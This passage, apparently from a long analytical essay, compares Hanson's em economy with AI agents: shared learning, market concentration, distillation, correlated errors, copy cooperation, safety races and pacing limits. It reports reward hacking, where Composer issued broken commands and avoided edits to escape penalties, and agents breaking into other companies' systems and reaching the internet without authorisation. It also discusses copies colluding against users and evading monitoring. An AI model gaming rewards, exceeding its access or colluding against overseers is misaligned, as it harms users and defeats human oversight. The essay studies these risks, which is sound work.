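| Once in a million | 400 times a day | 4 times a day |
| Once in 100 million | 4 times a day | once in 25 days |

The rival sees common problems often enough to learn from them, so Tab's advantage is mainly in the rare ones. Patel expects the same of agents that learn on the job. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth is unlikely to see something important that the other 999,999 missed. He also observes that earlier data advantages did little to stop competition between AI companies. Rivals can figure out how a new feature works and train on a leading model's outputs.

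Learning that is specific to one customer may be harder for rivals to overcome. An agent with six months of notes about a company's suppliers will do better than a new agent, so the customer may stay even if a competitor charges less. According to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel has cited Cursor as a coding tool whose users can currently switch without such a loss. Anthropic lets customers export their agents' memories as files, which should limit the loss of notes. Customers can't take lessons that a developer has trained into the weights of a closed model.

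If users' data is valuable enough, a developer may sell work below the cost of compute. Suppose a task costs $12 to run and its record is worth $2 as training data. The developer can charge $11 and still gain $1. In Hanson's economy, a worker who learns on the job would accept low pay now in return for higher pay later. An AI agent has no later pay, so the developer makes the investment and collects the return.

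### When every copy learns the same mistake

Composer shows how a fault in pooled learning can spread. Cursor at first left examples out of the training data if Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, and the share of conversations with edits began to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues corrected the reward in both cases.

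With ems, a bad habit picked up on the job stays with one worker until somebody copies her. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1% chance of learning the same false rule. If they learn separately, about ten of them will learn it, and their colleagues may correct them. If one shared update teaches them all, there is a 1% chance that all of them learn it and a 99% chance that none do. The average number of mistaken workers is ten in both cases, but a bank that uses them to review loans might survive having ten mistaken reviewers and fail if all 1,000 were mistaken.

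A mistake is easier to notice and undo when every copy shares it. Cursor can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users also expose cheating that a simulated test would miss, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. Users can see when an agent stops editing their code, but they are much less likely to notice if the model learns to produce errors that look like good work.

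Pooling also makes the copies more alike. Hanson warned in 1994 that a large family of em copies might lack diversity of thought and so be at a disadvantage in creative work. He later expected em teams to combine members with different sources of information and ways of thinking. Em copies become less alike as they work, but a developer that sends the same update to every instance removes even those differences. It may therefore be worth keeping some older versions running to check the new ones' work.

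## Will a few models do most of the work, and will their copies act together?

The number of different models matters if every copy of a model shares its mistakes. Hanson expected most wages in an em economy to go to about 1,000 clans, each consisting of all the copies of one person. People would know the members of each leading clan by a single name, such as John. The leading clans would know one another well and discriminate against rarer ones.

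Small differences in quality matter much more when an employer can copy the best worker. Suppose em hardware costs $5 an hour, and Ann can review 11 contracts an hour while Bob can review 10. If both were human, Ann would run out of time, and the remaining clients would hire Bob at a slightly lower price. If both are ems, copies of Ann can do all the reviews. Competition pushes the price of a review down to about 45 cents, which just covers her hardware. Each of Bob's reviews costs 50 cents in hardware, so nobody will run him. Shulman applied the same reasoning to groups. When wages barely cover the rent on a computer, a lineage with a modest advantage can outbid the others for the hardware they all need to run.

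Hanson did not expect one clan to do everything, because different people are best at different jobs. For AI, the closest equivalent of a clan is all the instances of one model. But models from the same developer share much of their data and training, so counting developers may be a better way to estimate the number of independent lineages than counting models.

### How concentrated is the AI market?

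Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and 1,000 equal clans would score 10. American regulators call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

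Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 1,149 from usage on the token marketplace OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, about what nine developers with equal shares would produce. Du found that the same index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34%. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Regulators lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by Du's figures.

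Generative AI revenue is more concentrated than OpenRouter usage. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI over $40 billion. The paper cites estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion for all generative AI. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* gives the two companies a much larger share, but it covers only 34 start-ups and so leaves out Google.

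| What the figure measures | Date | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | Largest developer 19% |
| Market share (Du) | Early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, top four firms 81% |
| Generative AI revenue (You and Bye) | Mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI together 53–60% |
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups (The Decoder) | 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI together 89% |

Chinese developers look much larger when measured by usage than by revenue. They accounted for about 66% of the usage in Akimitsu's data, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at only about 10% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined. Chinese models are usually much cheaper, and OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices. Revenue figures are also hard to compare, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only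 its share.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT about 79% of the market and Claude less than 1%. These can't be shares of revenue, since at the end of 2025 Anthropic was earning $9 billion a year, out of $30 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The paper also found that when one company launched a model, its rivals' user numbers tended to grow too. In a market growing this fast, a weaker model can lose share and still gain customers, so small differences in quality may not yet have had their full effect.

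Even the lowest of these scores is more than 100 times the score 1,000 equal clans would produce. AI work already comes from far fewer lineages than Hanson expected in an em economy.

### What could change the number of developers?

Training costs favour a small number of developers. Parents and schools have already trained the person whose brain becomes an em, whereas an AI developer has to pay for all of a model's training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A large developer also sees more of the rare problems that a model can learn from. Since one model can both check contracts and write software, employers have less need for a separate model for each profession.

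Chip production is much more concentrated than the market for models. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI chips, another does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory, and a third makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. These suppliers could sell to a hundred developers as easily as to ten, so their position does not itself reduce the number of models. But it lets a supplier, or the government that regulates it, decide who gets to compete, and the same would be true of em hardware.

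Open weights make it less likely that a few models will do most of the work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, found that concentration fell sharply, especially in early 2024, as international groups, online communities and then individuals began building on them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who says use of open-weight models surged because the flagship models are "too expensive".

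But many of these new suppliers sell variants of the same few base models. Cursor, for example, built its coding agent on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If a thousand companies each fine-tune the same base model, customers can choose among a thousand sellers but may be hiring from a single clan. Hanson's estimate allowed for about 1,000 useful mental tweaks, but a tweaked em still belongs to the clan of the person it came from.

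### Distillation as a kind of mind theft

Rivals can also copy a model without permission. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who got one copy of an em could duplicate it millions of times and torture the copies into working for them. He thought ems might protect themselves with skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in, and might avoid travelling as data over a network. In *The Age of Em*, he added that mind theft would expose an em's secrets and cost its investors their money.

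In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of something similar in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 and used them to train their own models. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to hide their identities and a grey market of "transfer stations" to get around regional bans. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale here and to the breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

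Someone who steals a copy of an em gets a complete worker, with all her skills and memories, as soon as the copying finishes. A company that distils a model gets only the model's answers and must still train a model of its own. Stealing the weights would be closer to mind theft. But distillation can be very cheap. At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. The rival still has to pay for its own computers, but a developer will find it harder to recover what it spent if competitors train on its model's answers.

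The advisory does not establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two models came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

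The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 18 July Axios had reported that a new Moonshot model rivalled it on important tests. If that model was Kimi K3, Moonshot had less than six weeks to use Fable 5's answers. That is enough time to improve a model but probably not to build most of one.

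The agencies advise American developers to subtly change their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful. A developer could flag honest customers by mistake, and they might get worse work without ever learning that they had been flagged.

### A simulated market for AI workers

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a freelance market to study what happens when workers can do many jobs at once. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains. The platform chooses among bidders by price and reputation, and an agent's reputation depends on how well it has done similar jobs.

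In one test, 100 agents made their choices at random. The more jobs an agent could accept at once, the more of the work went to the agents with the best reputations. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job, when a single agent could dominate the market, to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score. This supports Hanson's expectation that many clans would survive if jobs differ enough.

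Chiu and colleagues then had eight language models compete, along with two agents that followed fixed rules. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took the largest market share, 15%, mainly by bidding far below clients' budgets. GPT-5 took 14.2%. Each round had 16 jobs and no agent could do more than three, so no share could exceed about 19%. Because of that limit, the close shares don't show that the agents were evenly matched, and the experiment cannot show how much the best agent would have won if it could have copied itself freely.

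Chiu and colleagues worry that a few agents with good reputations could dominate real markets, but caution that their simulation is not a forecast. Real markets could be more concentrated than the simulated one, because a model's reputation covers all of its instances, while a new developer's model starts with no record. Hanson expected a shared reputation to help em clans in trades like contract law, where clients value standardised work. But a good score on a public test can give a new AI model a reputation within days, and customers have often switched soon after a better model appeared.

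### When every checker makes the same mistake

Suppose a company has three AI agents check each contract for a dangerous clause and goes with the majority. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the company has paid for two extra checks that don't reduce errors. A simple model of the cases between these extremes is that the agents share a single result in a fraction r of cases and err independently in the rest. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then also r, and the majority is wrong 10.4% + r × 9.6% of the time.

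| Correlation between errors | Wrong majority, three agents | Wrong majority, very many agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 12.3% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.8, a company could hire a million checkers and still get the wrong answer 16% of the time.

Using models from different developers only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Across 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% from guessing. Models from the same developer agreed slightly more often, but more accurate models also tended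 to agree more, even when their developers and designs differed.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are tempting and people would often choose them too. But a few pairs of models were suspiciously alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no public explanation.

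Later studies tested tasks without multiple-choice answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But that range wasn't measured in this study, and a set of questions with many surprising outcomes would make any sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

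*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods that reduce the influence of extreme values. Pairs of models from the same family were not clearly more alike than other pairs. When the same model answered a question several times, the random differences between its answers were almost independent, so averaging removed them but not the error that all the answers shared.

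Shared errors can also deprive people of a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have left only 0.3% without one. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since 20 perfect judges would all reject the same people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way cannot get around the mistake by applying elsewhere.

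In 1994 Hanson expected a clan's lack of diversity to matter mainly in creative work, but the AI evidence suggests that it also matters in routine checking. If a supplier finds a kind of contract clause that a popular model overlooks, it can use such clauses against every customer who relies on the model.

### Would copies be loyal to one another?

Hanson predicted that ems would trust members of their own clan more than people trust relatives or even identical twins. He expected clans to share finances and legal liability, and to discourage members from arguing or competing. Employers would need strong rules against nepotism, since an expert might favour another copy of herself.

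An AI judge can show a similar bias without any loyalty. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. A company that wants an unbiased review of an agent's work therefore has reason to avoid using the same model as the reviewer.

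Shulman thought that competition would push em clans much further, towards superorganisms whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expected even an em who cares only about her own future copies to want them to care about one another. If she will become two people and values both equally, she does best if each values the other as much as herself. The members could keep their values from drifting apart by working only briefly before being replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. They could then cooperate without contracts or courts.

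Shulman's most alarming example is a war between a superorganism and a society of self-interested ems. Either side could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own members to the counterattack. Self-interested ems would see a 90% chance of death as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat those losses as routine, since it deletes members every day and could replace the dead as soon as it had new hardware.

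Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that cooperation can bring great benefits without shared values. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade already produce most of those benefits, and that an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort.

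Hanson also thought shared values would be hard to maintain. Values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so copies that adapt to different jobs may come to want different things. A clan could avoid this by always starting from one central copy, but that copy might be worse at each job than a specialist, and the clan would lose most of what its members learned. He pointed out that organisms and small teams are far more unified in their values than species and nations are. He agreed that copies of one well-trained em would cooperate somewhat better than strangers, but he saw no reason for this to produce a superorganism the size of a civilisation.

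These objections are weaker for AI agents. An instance usually ends before it can change much, and its weights stay the same while it works. A developer can also train one model to do many jobs and teach the next version what the instances learned. Instances own nothing, so contracts and property cannot hold a group of them together, but the software that starts them can assign their work.

Copies with the same weights can still have different aims, however. Two companies can use the same model to negotiate with each other, and each expects its instance to take its side. Developers train models to serve whoever is using them, which works against loyalty between copies. Copies would be more like Shulman's superorganism if training had given the model a hidden aim of its own. Every instance would then have that aim from the start, and none would need to recruit the others.

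### How well do copies cooperate?

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows how being copies might help agents cooperate. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

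An agent facing a copy of itself might expect the copy to make the same choice. If the chance of this is q, the expected scores are:

cooperate: 3q

defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating has the higher expected score if q is above 5/7 (about 71%). Some philosophers reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. But an agent that accepts the reasoning could cooperate with a copy it cares nothing about. The similarity that makes copies poor checks on one another could also help them act together, including against the people who use them.

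Copies can compete too. In 25 of the simulated markets that Chiu and colleagues ran, the language-model agents all used GPT-5. Those prompted to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead won about 1.5 times the market share of those with standard prompts. The agents competed as instructed, but they apparently had no way to recognise one another, so the result does not show what they would do if they knew they were facing copies.

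Outside simulations, agents have also worked together without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into another company's systems.

Even copies with the same aims can work together badly, as Hanson pointed out in his reply to Shulman. One may misunderstand another's message or assume that somebody else has done a task. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, one long session has a 13% chance of getting everything right, and ten short ones have a 37% chance. Now suppose that ten agents share the job, and each pair that has to communicate has a 3% chance of a serious misunderstanding:

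| Set-up | Pairs that communicate | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in a long session | 0 | 13% |
| Ten agents that each report to a lead agent | 10 | 27% |
| Ten agents that all talk to one another | 45 | 9% |

The team does twice as well as the single agent if a lead agent handles all the communication, and worse if every agent talks to every other agent. The table assumes that the lead agent makes no mistakes. If it misreads the customer's request, all ten agents may do the wrong job, even if they make no other mistakes.

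## Can a developer hold back when its rivals do not?

Copies of one model may cooperate easily, but the companies and countries that run them are rivals. Writers on brain emulation expected this rivalry to defeat most attempts to slow copying. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One limits copying, so its economy doubles every eight weeks, while the other's doubles every four. After 24 weeks, the first economy is eight times its original size and the second is 64 times. Shulman expected the slower country either to drop its limits or to fall under the influence of the other, which might by then be strong enough to disarm it.

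Hanson had made a similar forecast in 1994. He wrote that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay ems until some country allowed them. He also thought the delay would do harm because computers would keep improving. Ems would then be cheaper to copy and faster when they arrived, the earliest ones would have a bigger advantage over latecomers, and the change would be more sudden. He advised politicians who felt forced to act to tax ems and their copies and give the money to people who lost out.

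### Could anyone police hidden copies?

*The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007) covers whether governments could enforce a limit. James Hughes, a bioethicist, wanted laws on em wages, working hours and reproduction. Hanson asked him to imagine that an em costs $1 a year to run but has a legal wage of $100. An em who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers would have to pay them $1 million a year under the law. He could instead secretly make 10,000 copies of himself and run them for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him.

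To stop John, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an em efficiently, or work out how many workers it took to make each product. They would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which Hanson thought would require global governance. He could hardly imagine regulation raising em wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

Hughes agreed about global governance, but thought technology would make enforcement cheaper. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received only two tickets in ten years. A tracker in each car could catch every offence, and voters could then decide whether they wanted that much enforcement.

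Hanson also had a moral reservation about a high legal wage. It would prevent most ems from ever existing, and he thinks it is good to create a life worth living. He therefore accepts a competitive em world partly because of his values, and somebody who gives no weight to people who might have existed could accept his economics and still want strict limits.

### The case for a single power

Hanson's em world is multipolar, meaning that several powers compete and none can control the rest. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) feared that unchecked competition could gradually eliminate every kind of being that people care about, while still producing complex, intelligent organisations. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a global policy that changes which traits succeed.

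Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, uses the term "singleton" for a power able to carry out such a policy, a single decision-maker at the top level with no serious rival. His examples include a world government, a superintelligent machine and even a moral code that enough people adopt and enforce on one another. A singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Its attraction is that it could solve problems that many independent powers cannot.

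Shulman described how two states that distrust each other could staff a joint inspection team with em copies from both sides. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and their employers would regularly reset them to an earlier saved state, so that neither side could use them as spies. Copies of one trusted em could also police a population closely, with as many as one officer for every other resident. Shulman saw that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. He hoped that careful selection of the earliest ems would favour the better outcome, but people would have to make that selection before they had any experience of ems.

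### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition between AI developers as a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

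A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and both teams know that the leader's capability is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.6. If the leader keeps its safety at 0.5, it scores 0.4. The follower can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and it will, since a nearly 20% chance of success is better than losing, which gets it nothing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, where the follower could only tie by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If e were 0.5, the follower would mind losing less, and the leader could keep its safety at 0.6.

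When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams (n = 2) and µ and e at 1, safety is 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by a further 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × 0.5. It also loses 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the two effects cancel. With five teams, it would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so it loses less from the extra risk, and every team cuts safety to 0.2.

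These are the chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely with more teams in every row, although the effect can reverse if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to hurry if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

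The model covers a single race with one winner, in which safety only slows a team down, and it leaves out laws, repeat customers and second chances. Nobody can measure µ or e, so the percentages are illustrations. The model's predictions can still be compared with how developers behave when a rival gets close or takes fewer precautions.

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned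 that it would add little to the risk if a rival was already endangering the world.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. The new policy still allowed for a delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is close to the model's prediction that only a team with a lead can put much effort into safety without losing the race.

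OpenAI's conduct later that year looks like evidence against the model. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and because its coming model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model got unauthorised access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

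OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But a company that has an incident learns that it was taking more risk than it intended. Even a team that had knowingly accepted a 50% risk would slow down if it learned the true risk was 80%. The pauses also lasted less than four weeks in total. They show that a developer can stop temporarily to fix a problem, which is easier than staying behind its rivals permanently.

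Anthropic's delay is better evidence against the economic model, because no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks and says more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Six weeks is over half the time between the launches of Fable 5.1 and 5.2. However, a developer can keep improving its existing models by reinforcement learning while it postpones pre-training, so Anthropic may lose less ground than the dates suggest.

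In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies can also compete to be safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The model omits this effect, since its teams gain nothing from a good reputation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which makes others race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants the law to set speed limits.

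The framework clauses are the clearest support for the model because they make safety depend on what rivals do. The pauses fit a mild version of the model, with few teams and moderate enmity, in which developers keep some safety but less than they would if they could trust one another. They count against a cruder version in which nobody ever slows down.

### What should a common limit measure?

Armstrong and colleagues noted that teams could escape the race by agreement. An agreement needs a limit that outsiders can check. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

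Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but found three faults with using loss as a limit.

A model's loss does not measure what it gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's paper. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

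A developer could also raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They think limiting perplexity would do some good, though less than other proposals.

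Kaplan's last objection is that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

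Kaplan works for a competitor of the company whose measure he criticises, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is valid regardless of who makes it. His broader set of measures would be harder to cheat but also harder to turn into a single limit that nobody may exceed.

Sharing such figures tests the model's prediction that information is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki, who acknowledged that OpenAI's loss curve gives competitors a clearer view of its position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In the model, a leader that learns how close its rivals are may cut its safety precautions. Without the same information, though, developers cannot tell whether the others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy can hinder trust.

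Developers also keep secrets that would help rivals build better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. Outside inspectors can see such evidence without publishing it, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This arrangement is a modest version of Shulman's joint inspection teams, with humans as the inspectors.

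### Large training runs are easier to watch than copies

Hanson's inspectors had to look for ems on any suitable computer. A government that wants to slow frontier AI can monitor training instead, which takes far more hardware in one place. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a month at 40% of their rated speed. A company cannot easily hide the building, the power supply or the chip order, which only a few suppliers could fill.

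Better training methods make this kind of policing harder. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a month-long training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 three years from now.

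Governments have a fair chance of slowing the arrival of stronger models, but very little chance of limiting how many copies of a model people run once its weights are published. By Erdil's idealised figures, a single H100 can work on about 300 answers at once with a 70-billion-parameter model, so 34 chips could run 10,000 instances. Real systems might need several times as many chips, but these would still fit in an ordinary server room.

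The gap between leaders and followers also limits how long a pause can last. If open-weight models are about six months behind, a six-week pause would shrink the leaders' lead by about a quarter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the loss would be smaller, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil from and less to steal. In the two em economies, by contrast, the careful country's restraint did not slow its neighbour. How much a pause would slow Chinese developers depends on how much they rely on American models, which outsiders do not know.

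Pausing also means giving up less when growth is slower. Capacity to run agents doubles in about five and a half months, compared with weeks in an em economy, so governments have more time to negotiate. They also have some backing inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI.

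### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could harm people even if no AI caused a disaster or tried to seize power. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need humans to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them.

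A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in healthy, educated and reasonably contented workers. If AI companies later provide 80% of its revenue, ministers have more reason to keep those companies happy. The companies can also spend profits on lobbying and on AI systems that shape what voters read. Each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible at the time, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind rivals that go ahead. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could eventually lose their influence for good, and that making each AI obey its user would not prevent this, because the user may be an institution that no longer needs people.

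Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this would happen if developers could make each AI do what its user intends at little extra cost. People with capable, loyal advisers could ask where current trends were leading and act before they lost the power to change them. Hanson offered a different reassurance in his 1994 essay. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he observed, but they would have to worry about which group came next, and some of their best friends are tall. He expected ems to respect human property for similar reasons, as long as they lived under the same laws and institutions as everyone else.

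A developer may understand the race and still be afraid to slow down, just as a worker may understand that her government is losing interest in her and be unable to do much about it alone. Greenblatt's argument is strongest while people can still act on it because they have votes, savings and work that others need, so it supports settling their legal claims on income and government early. Hanson's argument holds only if AI agents, or whoever controls them, depend on the same property rights as ordinary people. An agent that owns nothing has no property to protect, so any reassurance depends on its owners, who may find that they can change the law in their favour.

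## Which predictions depended on the workers being human?

Hanson's hope that ems would leave human property alone depends on how people treat one another. Much of the detail in his book also depends on human behaviour rather than on copying. For example, he predicts that ems will tend to be married and religious and to rise early, that teams under pressure will swear and tease, and that poor ems will care more about honour and hierarchy than rich people do today.

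### What each prediction rests on

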